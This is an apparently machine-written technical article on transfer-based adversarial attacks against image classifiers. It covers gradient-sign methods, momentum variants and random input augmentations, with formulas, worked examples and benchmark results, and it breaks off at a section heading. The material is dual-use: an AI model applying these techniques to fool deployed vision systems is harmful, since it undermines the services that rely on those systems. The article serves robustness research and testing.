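# Image augmentation against overfitting in iterative adversarial attacks: random brightness and the fast gradient sign family

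## Adversarial images, surrogate models and transfer

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). One of their figures shows ordinary photographs that the network labels "ostrich" after barely visible changes. They also found that an image built against one network often misleads another. This is called transfer, and it matters for security because an attacker can compute the image on their own classifier and then use it against a system they have no access to.

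Attacks that refine an image over many small steps nearly always fool the surrogate model whose gradients they use, but they often fail to transfer to other classifiers. Researchers call this overfitting, a term borrowed from the training of neural networks, along with a remedy, which is to change the image at random before each step. *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses this remedy, dimming the image by a random factor. Other methods resize the image, shift it or average the gradients over several dimmed copies.

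### What an ImageNet classifier computes

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifiers in this literature sort pictures into 1,000 of its categories. A typical one is Inception-v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) described in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. It takes a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the input is a list of 268,203 numbers. The output is a list of 1,000 raw scores, one per category, which a formula known as softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1:

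$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

Here x is the image and z_k is the score for category k. The predicted label is the category with the highest probability.

The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image x with true label y is −log p(y | x). The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

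Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's internal weights. The training program uses backpropagation to compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one entry for each of the 268,203 input values. The sign of an entry shows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss would change.

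*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial images on the fact that the gradient has a great many entries, though each is tiny. If the average magnitude of 268,203 entries is one millionth per step of pixel value, and the loss is roughly linear over short distances, then moving every value by 16 steps in the direction that raises the loss increases it by 16 × 0.000001 × 268,203, or about 4.3. This lowers the probability of the true label from 0.9 to roughly 0.01. Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss, because increases from some pixels cancel decreases from others. If the entries all had equal magnitude, the typical net change would be below 0.01.

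Real networks are not linear, but experiments also show that adversarial distortion causes more errors than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues tested small networks that read handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One network misclassified every adversarial image at an average distortion of 0.058, but made no errors under larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adversarial images built against a similar but wider network raised the first network's error to 20.3%, which was early evidence of transfer.

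### The attack as a constrained problem

Without some limit on the changes the task would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a panda with a photograph of an ostrich. The standard formulation, which Yang and colleagues also use, is

$$\max_{x^{adv}} J(\theta, x^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where J is the loss, θ stands for the classifier's weights, x is the original image and x^adv the altered one. The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single value. In words: make the loss on the true label as high as possible while no pixel value moves by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The gradient-sign attacks are different recipes for an approximate solution.

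Most transfer experiments use a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 6% of the range. Papers also write it as 16/255, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Inception networks rescale their input to run from −1 to 1, where the same budget is about 0.125. Attacks work on these fractional values, but common image files store whole numbers. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that rounding to a valid image can undo a very small perturbation. This matters little with a budget of 16, since rounding changes each value by at most 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

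The rule assumes that small pixel changes do not alter the true content of a picture. It also poorly matches what real attackers do, since they need not limit themselves to tiny changes spread evenly over an image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this mismatch in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the rule because it is precise enough to test against and because a classifier that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones. However, a classifier that withstands every change of up to 16 steps may still fail on a rotated picture or one with a sticker on it.

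### What the attacker knows

A threat model defines an attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. Most work on augmentation considers untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the adversary chooses a specific wrong label in advance, such as "ostrich", and succeeds only if the model assigns it.

Attacks differ more sharply in what the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, though many can still send images to the classifier and see its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred methods, divides these query-based attacks into score-based ones, which use the numerical outputs, and decision-based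 ones, which use only the final label.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on a surrogate model, a classifier whose gradients are available, and then presents it to the target model, whose gradients are unavailable. The attacker does not query the target while computing the image, and so has no feedback with which to correct a failed attempt. Other papers call the surrogate a source or substitute model and the target a victim.

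Some attacks combine queries with a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a surrogate on the returned labels, and built adversarial images on it. The hosted classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, computed adversarial images on public ImageNet networks without querying the target. They then submitted the images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Some of the images succeeded even as targeted attacks, at a low rate that *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports as 18%.

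Transfer is usually easier in the laboratory than against a commercial system. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) formally define a transfer attacker as one who knows the target's architecture and training procedure but not its weights. Their experiments give the attacker a further advantage, as they acknowledge, because the surrogate and target share the same training data. Most transfer experiments between public ImageNet networks do the same. A high transfer rate between two such networks is therefore weak evidence about a commercial system trained on other data.

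### Why researchers build attacks

Carlini and colleagues list three motives. One is security, since some people will benefit from a system's mistakes. Another is to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision. The third is worst-case testing, in which an attack searches directly for failures that random trials could miss. They calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

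When the attack used in such a test finds no adversarial examples, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak, and the result alone does not show which. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced a way to detect weak attacks. They modify a network slightly so that an adversarial example exists for every input, then run the attack again. An attack that still finds none is too weak to show that the original classifier is robust. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed this check. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had earlier used stronger attacks to reduce the accuracy of several defences to near zero.

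An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows how a weak attack can make a network seem more robust than it is, and how transfer can reveal the problem. They examined a version of Inception-v3 that other researchers had trained on adversarial images from a one-step attack. With full access to the network, the same attack raised its error rate only from 22.0% on untouched pictures to 26.6%. Adversarial images made on an ordinary Inception-v4, without access to the defended network, raised the error to 36.3%, and a one-step attack that first took a small random step raised it to 64.8%. Training had left the network with gradients that pointed in the wrong direction near each picture, but had not removed most of its weakness.

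A transfer attack can expose a defence that only makes its own gradients less useful to an attacker, but it cannot certify that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. Better transfer methods raise the lower bound on how vulnerable a classifier is, which is the main defensive argument for publishing them.

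### The models that recur

The same few networks appear in paper after paper, which makes results easier to compare and also narrows what they cover.

- **Inception-v3** passes the image through blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side. It has fewer than 25 million weights and gets the top label wrong on about 21% of ImageNet validation images.
- **Inception-v4** is a larger and more uniform design with more of those blocks, from Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016), in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*. Its error is 20.0%.
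- **Inception-ResNet-v2**, from the same paper, has an error of 19.9% and adds residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.
- **ResNet-101** is a network of 101 layers built around such shortcuts, without the Inception blocks.
- **Vision transformers** cut the image into patches and compute relations among them, where the older networks slide small filters across the picture. They are common targets in recent benchmarks.
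- **Ensemble-adversarially trained models** are Inception networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained partly on adversarial images from other, fixed networks. Papers use three of them: two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2.

Three of the four ordinary convolutional networks in this list belong to the Inception family, so much of the published transfer is between related architectures. It is unclear how much this helps. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial images made on ResNets did not reliably transfer better to another ResNet than images made on an unrelated network, but they had only 100 test images, so a difference of one percentage point was a single image. An ordinary Inception-v3, which is also a popular surrogate, was among the fixed networks that supplied training images for all three defended models. Attacks made on Inception-v3 are therefore tested against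 models already trained on one-step attacks from the same architecture.

### Counting success

The success rate of an untargeted attack is a classifier's error rate on the adversarial images. It is called the white-box success rate when measured on the surrogate and the transfer success rate when measured on a target. Researchers normally start from images that the classifiers label correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 such images, one per category.

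For example, an attack might alter ten pictures that the surrogate and target models both label correctly. If the surrogate then mislabels nine and the target mislabels four, the white-box success rate is 90% and the transfer success rate is 40%. If the attacker wanted every picture labeled "ostrich" and the target gave that label to one, the targeted transfer rate would be 10%.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that counts only the images that already fool the surrogate. Suppose that ten adversarial images cause nine errors on the surrogate and four on the target, and that three of those four images also fooled the surrogate. The fooling rate is three out of nine, or 33%, whereas dividing the target's errors by all ten images gives 40%. The choice of denominator is one of several ways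 in which success rates can mislead.

Transfer rates also mean little without the perturbation budget. GoogLeNet mislabelled 89% of the untargeted images that Liu and colleagues computed on a 152-layer ResNet, a high transfer rate, but the average root mean square distortion of those images was about 23 steps per pixel value. Under a budget of 16 steps, it could not have exceeded 16.

At the standard budget, Wang and colleagues ran the basic iterative attack, which repeats small gradient steps, on a 50-layer ResNet. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of the images against that model, but the same images succeeded 17.7% of the time against Inception-v3 and 7.5% against the vision transformer ViT.

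Yang and colleagues liken this kind of gap to the one between a network's results on its training set and its test set. The adversarial image corresponds to the network being trained, the surrogate to the training set and the targets to the test set. A network that overfits has learned accidental details of its training pictures and does worse on new ones. Engineers counter this with data augmentation. They train the network on randomly shifted, flipped or recoloured copies of each picture, with the same label, so that it cannot rely on the exact pixels of any one version.

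## Gradient-sign attacks from one step to momentum

The comparison with training grew out of work on the fast gradient sign attacks, a family of short algorithms that approximately solve the attacker's constrained problem. They differ in how many gradients they compute and how they combine them. Computing more gradients makes these attacks much better at fooling the surrogate, but it can make them worse at fooling other networks.

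### One step

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as if it were linear near the original image. Let η_i be the change to the i-th pixel value and d_i the matching entry of the gradient. Then

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i d_i\,\eta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every η_i stays between −ε and ε. Because the limit applies to each value separately, the pixels do not compete for a shared allowance, and the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If d_i is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The size of d_i determines how much the pixel adds to the loss, which is ε|d_i|, but has no bearing on how far to move it. Only the sign remains:

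$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign therefore comes from the choice of limit. If the attacker instead had to limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), a larger change to one pixel would leave less room for changes to the others, and the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient itself. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this version the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*.

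FGSM needs one gradient evaluation, a single forward and backward pass through the surrogate. For logistic regression, which classifies an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

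For a deep network, the linear formula is only an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. FGSM fooled Dong and colleagues' Inception-v3 surrogate on 72.3% of images at the standard budget of 16, but less often at larger budgets.

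### Many small steps

An obvious repair is to take a small step, compute a new gradient at the altered image and step again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. Most later papers call it I-FGSM:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y))\right\}, \quad x_0^{adv} = x$$

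Here α is the step size. The clipping function pulls each value back into the permitted range, which depends on the original value x_i:

$$\mathrm{Clip}\{x'\}_i = \min\left\{255,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\right\}$$

With a budget of 16, a pixel value that started at 250 may end anywhere from 234 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 at the standard budget of 16. Transfer papers now mostly use ten steps of 1.6. As Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, the attack then cannot exceed the budget, because the ten steps add up to exactly 16. Clipping is needed only to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. A pixel changes by the full 16 only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps.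 With seven steps up and three down, it ends 6.4 above its starting value.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure with a random starting point inside the budget and no fixed link between step size and number of steps, so it does need the clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to explore the loss around handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They started from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses were nearly identical, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random ones and almost at right angles to each other. If large ImageNet networks behave the same way, many unrelated perturbations fool the surrogate about equally well, and its loss poorly predicts which will fool another network.

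### Adding momentum

I-FGSM forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken the step. MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, keeps a running total and steps in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d^{(t)}}{\lVert d^{(t)} \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

Here d^(t) is the gradient of the loss at the current image, and the total g starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same overall weight, which Dong and colleagues considered necessary because its size varies from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 the total is a plain sum of all normalised gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0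 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at around 1, which became the standard setting.

In a small example of the effect, three pixel values, A, B and C, start at 100, 150 and 200. The budget is 16, the step is 1.6 and μ is 1. Both methods receive the same gradients here, although in a real attack the gradients would differ once the methods had produced different images.

| Step | Gradient (A, B, C) | Normalised | Running total | I-FGSM moves | MI-FGSM moves |
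|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, −1 | 0.3, 0.6, −0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, −0.1 | +1.6, +1.6, −1.6 | +1.6, +1.6, −1.6 |
| 2 | 2, −1, 2 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | +1.6, −1.6, +1.6 | +1.6, +1.6, +1.6 |
| 3 | 16, −8, −16 | 0.4, −0.2, −0.4 | 1.1, 0.2, −0.1 | +1.6, −1.6, −1.6 | +1.6, +1.6, −1.6 |

I-FGSM ends at 104.8, 148.4 and 198.4, and MI-FGSM at 104.8, 154.8 and 198.4. They differ only in pixel B, whose gradient was strongly positive once and then weakly negative twice. I-FGSM reverses B at the second step, but MI-FGSM keeps increasing it because the early gradient still outweighs the later ones. Without normalisation, the large gradients of the third step would have turned B's total negative (6 − 1 − 8 = −3). Pixel C reverses even with momentum. FGSM, which uses only the first gradient, would have moved the pixels to 116, 166 and 184 in one step.

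Dong and colleagues measured this steadiness on Inception-v3 by comparing the directions of successive updates. The directions were more similar under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference.

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed a refinement of momentum from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. Since the running total will carry the image further in its current direction anyway, their NI-FGSM first jumps ahead and computes the gradient there:

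$$x_t^{nes} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

The rest is the same as in MI-FGSM, except that the gradient is taken at x^nes. The scale of g matters here, unlike in MI-FGSM, which uses only its sign. In a ten-step attack, the formula taken literally spreads a total of at most 9 over 268,203 values, so the average jump is less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum makes the jump comparable to an ordinary step, and the reported gains presumably depend on similar scaling.

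Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, compared the two methods with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. NI-FGSM raised the transfer success rate on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 51.7%, but changed the rates on the three ensemble-adversarially trained models by less than half a percentage point. Their own addition, variance tuning, also uses gradients from around the current image:

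$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

Each r_i is random noise of up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 brightness steps per value, and N is 20. The attack adds the V from the previous step to the current gradient before normalising. Despite its name, V is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance. If the gradient changes little from one step to the next, the corrected gradient is close to the average gradient over the noisy copies. Adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM raised transfer to Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, but required 21 gradient evaluations per step instead of one.

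### More steps, less transfer

Lin and colleagues ran the older attacks on Inception-v3 alongside their own. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column is the average of their figures for the three ensemble-adversarially trained models.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Ensemble-adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
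| FGSM | 67.1 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 8.3 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 15.3 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 99.5 | 17.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 41.0 | 10.7 |

I-FGSM computed a new gradient at every step and fooled the surrogate almost every time, yet it did worse than FGSM on every target. PGD did worse still on the three ordinary targets, perhaps because of its random start. Tramèr and colleagues found that taking a random step before a single gradient step also greatly reduced transfer. The random step used up half the budget, which left less for moving in the gradient's direction.

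Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark shows the same pattern with newer networks. It reports average success rates of 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for I-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM, but these include the surrogate, a 50-layer ResNet. Across the other twelve models, the averages are about 28.7%, 21.7% and 33.1%, which widens FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from 2.6 to 7 percentage points. FGSM fooled one target, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time, more often than it fooled the surrogate (49.2%).

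The pattern has exceptions. Dong and colleagues tested twelve surrogate-target pairs drawn from four networks, and I-FGSM beat FGSM in two of them. In both, the target was Inception-v3 and the surrogate was another Inception network. MI-FGSM beat both older attacks in all twelve pairs.

Iterative attacks can transfer less well than one-step attacks even between networks with the same architecture. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports tests on two copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Of the FGSM images that fooled one copy, 56% also fooled the other, against 46% for the basic iterative method. When an error counted only if the true label was outside the network's top five guesses, the rates were 50% for FGSM and 15% for the iterative method. The paper suggests that iterative methods may "overfit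 to specific network parameters", an early use of the term for this problem.

The effect also appears outside image recognition. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) describes attacks on malware detectors. The attacks were computed on a neural network and then tried on a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees. FGSM succeeded more often than PGD against the random forest.

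### Overfitting and two rival explanations

Researchers use "overfit" here in two senses. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, infer overfitting from the fact that attacks nearly always succeed more often on the surrogate than on other models. That gap alone is weak evidence, since an attacker who can use a network's own gradients should do better against it. The second sense, a decline in transfer as the attack continues, is closer to what the term means in training, where a network keeps improving on its training pictures while getting worse on new ones. Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM's transfer from Inception-v3 gradually fell as they raised the number of steps from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

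However, their step size was always the budget divided by the number of steps, so the one-step attack moved pixels by 16 at once and the ten-step attack by 1.6 at a time. The size of the perturbation therefore remains a possible explanation. Under the same limit, FGSM moves virtually every pixel by the full budget, whereas I-FGSM moves many by less because their gradients change sign between steps. Dong and colleagues raise the same possibility for momentum, whose steadier updates produce a perturbation of greater Euclidean length.

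In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to the sign function instead. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, they found that I-FGSM's transfer rate peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after twenty. The sign of a gradient entry d_i is d_i/|d_i|, so a sign step of α is equivalent to an ordinary gradient step of size α/|d_i|. As the gradient approaches zero near a maximum, this effective step size grows without limit, and the attack overshoots or oscillates. Tao and colleagues replaced the sign with a rule under which the effective step size for each pixel can only shrink, and they report better transfer and greater stability. If that is right, I-FGSM transfers badly partly because it optimises badly, which is nearly the opposite of overfitting the surrogate.

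Another experiment by Dong and colleagues supports the overfitting explanation. They computed attacks on three networks at once, averaging the networks' raw scores, and tested the images on a fourth. I-FGSM now transferred better than FGSM, whichever network was held out. With Inception-v3 held out, the success rates were 45.7% for FGSM, 72.1% for I-FGSM and 87.9% for MI-FGSM. FGSM still moved pixels by the full budget, and I-FGSM still used the sign function, so neither perturbation size nor the sign function easily explains the reversal on its own. Overfitting can explain it, because extra optimisation is less likely to exploit one network's quirks when the image has to fool three.

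### The analogy with training

Yang and colleagues compare generating an adversarial image to training a model, as Dong and colleagues did in 2017. Lin and colleagues used the comparison to design attacks. The pixel values correspond to the weights, the surrogate model to the training data, and the target models to the test data, so transfer corresponds to accuracy on new pictures.

The analogy with training a network is loose in places. ImageNet has more than a million training images, but an attack on a single surrogate sets 268,203 pixel values using the equivalent of one training example, so some overfitting would not be surprising. Test images also normally come from the same source as the training images, whereas a vision transformer and a ResNet are different kinds of network. An attack that fails to transfer between them may have overfitted, or the two networks may share few weaknesses.

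Lin and colleagues drew two remedies from the analogy. One is a better optimiser, such as momentum or Nesterov's refinement, which often helps trained networks do better on new data. This is a surprising remedy for overfitting, because a better optimiser should also fit the surrogate more closely. Dong and colleagues argue that I-FGSM gets stuck in "poor local maxima", small regions where the surrogate misclassifies the image but other networks do not, and that momentum carries the image past them. These maxima need not be poor for the surrogate itself, since the final losses in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues were so similar.

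The other remedy is more training data, which here means more models. Attacking several networks at once works, as the three-network experiment showed, but the attacker has to obtain or train them, and each one adds computation to every step. Augmentation is a less demanding substitute. Lin and colleagues treat a network that receives a changed copy of the image, such as a dimmed one, as a new model, provided that the change leaves the loss roughly the same. One surrogate can then stand in for many models, although they all share its weights. Later experiments tested whether this is why augmentation improves transfer.

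## Putting random image changes inside the attack loop

An augmented attack is MI-FGSM, except that the surrogate receives changed copies of the current image and the attack follows their gradients instead of the image's own. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form that covers most such methods. Each step runs as follows.

1. Make m changed copies of the current adversarial image, for example by resizing or dimming it.
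2. Run each copy through the surrogate and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels of the unchanged image.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Divide the average by the sum of its absolute values and add the result to the running total.
5. Move each pixel value of the unchanged image by α in the direction of the total's sign, and clip.

In symbols, with T_i for the i-th change, the average is

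$$\bar d^{(t)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(T_i(x_t^{adv}), y)$$

It takes the place of the single gradient d^(t) in the MI-FGSM update, which otherwise stays the same.

The attack uses the copies only to compute gradients and discards them after each step. The target receives the perturbed image at its original size and brightness. The perturbation budget therefore doesn't apply to the copies, which may differ from the original by far more than 16 brightness levels. If m is 1 and the change leaves the image as it was, the loop is plain MI-FGSM.

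*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already used a similar loop for another purpose. It introduced "expectation over transformation" to build adversarial images and objects that keep fooling a known network as the angle and viewpoint change. The method draws new random transformations at every step and differentiates through them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that the gradient of an average over transformations equals the average of the gradients. The mean gradient over m random copies therefore estimates the gradient of the average loss over all the copies the attacker might have drawn.

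### Passing the gradient back through the change

Backpropagation through the surrogate gives a gradient for the pixels that the network received, which are those of the copy. The attack needs a gradient for the pixels it can alter. If z = T(x) is the copy, the chain rule links the two:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

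Each original pixel collects the gradients of all the copy's pixels that depend on it, weighted by how strongly they depend on it.

Enlarging a row of three pixels, A, B and C, by duplicating the nearest pixel can give A, A, B, C. Padding with a zero on the left then gives 0, A, A, B, C. If the surrogate's gradient for these five inputs is 5, 2, −3, 4, 1, the 5 is discarded because the padding depends on no original pixel. A appears twice, so its gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, while B's is 4 and C's is 1. The attack therefore lowers A and raises B and C.

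Other image changes affect the gradient in equally simple ways. Halving the brightness halves the gradient on its way back, and shifting the image three pixels to the right shifts the gradient three pixels to the left. A greyscale copy puts the same weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values into all three channels. Because the weights are positive, the gradients for the three values always have the same sign, so an attack that used only greyscale copies would raise or lower all three values together.

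The random draw doesn't complicate the gradient calculation. The program picks a size or a shift before the forward pass and holds it fixed during the backward pass, so it differentiates a fixed operation.

The change has to be differentiable with respect to the pixels. Rounding every value to one of eight levels, for instance, produces an output that stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and no gradient reaches the image. One workaround is the straight-through estimator, which applies the change in the forward pass but treats it as having no effect in the backward pass. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used this estimator against a defence that randomly transformed its inputs, and averaged the gradient over ten samples at each step. The random transformations then no longer made the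 network more robust.

### The change, the copies and the probability

An attacker can separately set which change to make, how many copies to make per step, and the probability p of applying the change, although papers usually present these choices as a package. The original diverse input method (DIM) uses one copy per step and resizes it with a probability of 0.5. The scale-invariant method (SIM) makes five copies at fixed brightness levels, one of them unchanged. If SIM transfers better than DIM in a test, the cause may be the dimming or the four extra copies. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that any augmentation can average over several copies. They gave every method in their benchmark one copy per step to limit the computation.

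In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DIM succeeded on about 45.6% of images, averaged over the twelve models other than the surrogate. A variant called the diversity ensemble method, which averages over several resized copies, succeeded on 65.5%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of copies, because the variant also resizes more aggressively, as Gu and colleagues describe.

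A ten-step attack with one random copy per step needs 10 gradient evaluations, the same as MI-FGSM. With five copies per step, it needs 50, but averaging their gradients makes the attack direction steadier. If the copies' gradients vary independently around their mean, averaging five of them divides the variance by five and the typical error by about 2.2.

Momentum already provides some of this averaging. With a decay factor of 1, the running total at the tenth step includes all ten gradients, each from a different random copy. Chance affects the single-copy attack most at the start, when the total includes only one or two gradients. Its ten gradients also come from successive versions of the image, whereas making five copies at one step gives five surrogate gradients for the same version.

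Yun and colleagues timed several attacks on Inception-v3, using an Nvidia A5000 graphics card. All of these took ten steps.

| Attack | Copies per step | Gradient evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, SIM and the translation-invariant method | 5 | 50 | 0.72 |
| The same, with greyscale copies added | 10 | 100 | 1.10 |
| The first attack with variance tuning | 105 | 1,050 | 11.29 |
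| 33 augmentations together | 165 | 1,650 | 40.27 |
| A sample of 30 of those 165 copies | 30 | 300 | 5.54 |

The slowest attack uses 33 times as many evaluations as the fastest but takes 56 times as long, because some augmentations are slow to compute and the programmers had not optimised the larger attacks. Most of the slowest attack's 165 copies were redundant, since an attack using a sample of 30 transferred about as well.

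Yun and colleagues consider running time a minor concern because an attacker computes the images offline and only once per surrogate. That is reasonable for someone who needs a few hundred images. The amount of computation matters more when comparing methods, since an attack with 50 evaluations may beat one with 10 for reasons unrelated to its choice of augmentation.

The probability p costs nothing, because the attack computes one gradient per copy whether it changes the image or not. With one copy per step, the expected gradient is a mixture:

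$$p\;\mathbb{E}_T\left[\nabla_x J(T(x), y)\right] + (1-p)\,\nabla_x J(x, y)$$

Setting p = 0 turns the augmentation off, while at p = 1 the surrogate never receives the unchanged image during the attack, which may lower the white-box success rate. An attack that uses several copies of the image can get a similar mix of changed and unchanged inputs without relying on chance by always including the original, as SIM does.

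### Serial and parallel composition

An attacker who wants both resizing and greyscale can apply them one after the other to the same copy, or make one resized copy and one greyscale copy. Yun and colleagues call these serial and parallel composition. In the serial case, the gradient passes back through both changes in reverse order. In the parallel case, each copy's gradient passes back through only one change, and the attack averages the gradients.

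Applying augmentations in series multiplies the number of copies each produces, while applying them in parallel adds them. Three augmentations that each produce five variants give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 copies in series but only 15 in parallel. If each augmentation in the series makes a single random draw, however, the chain produces only one copy and requires one gradient evaluation.

When augmentations are applied in series, their order affects the resulting image. For example, turning a picture grey and then pasting in a patch from another photograph leaves a coloured patch on a grey background, while the reverse order turns everything grey. With 46 augmentations, there are far too many possible orders to test them all.

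Long chains also damage the picture. Yun and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with the same set of augmentations composed in parallel and in series. The average transfer success rate on their other ImageNet models was 88.9% with parallel composition and 26.1% with serial composition. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 82.4% of the parallel copies of unattacked pictures, but only 21.0% of the serial ones. If the surrogate can no longer recognise a copy, its gradient contains little information about how to hide the object in the original.

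This result is not evidence against short chains of mild changes. Yun and colleagues still applied DIM, SIM and the translation-invariant method in series, as earlier attacks had. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which also made a single copy per step, longer combinations generally gave stronger attacks. But adding brightness scaling to their best combination weakened the attack slightly, raising the average accuracy of the attacked models from 42.42% to 43.12%.

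### Random resizing and padding

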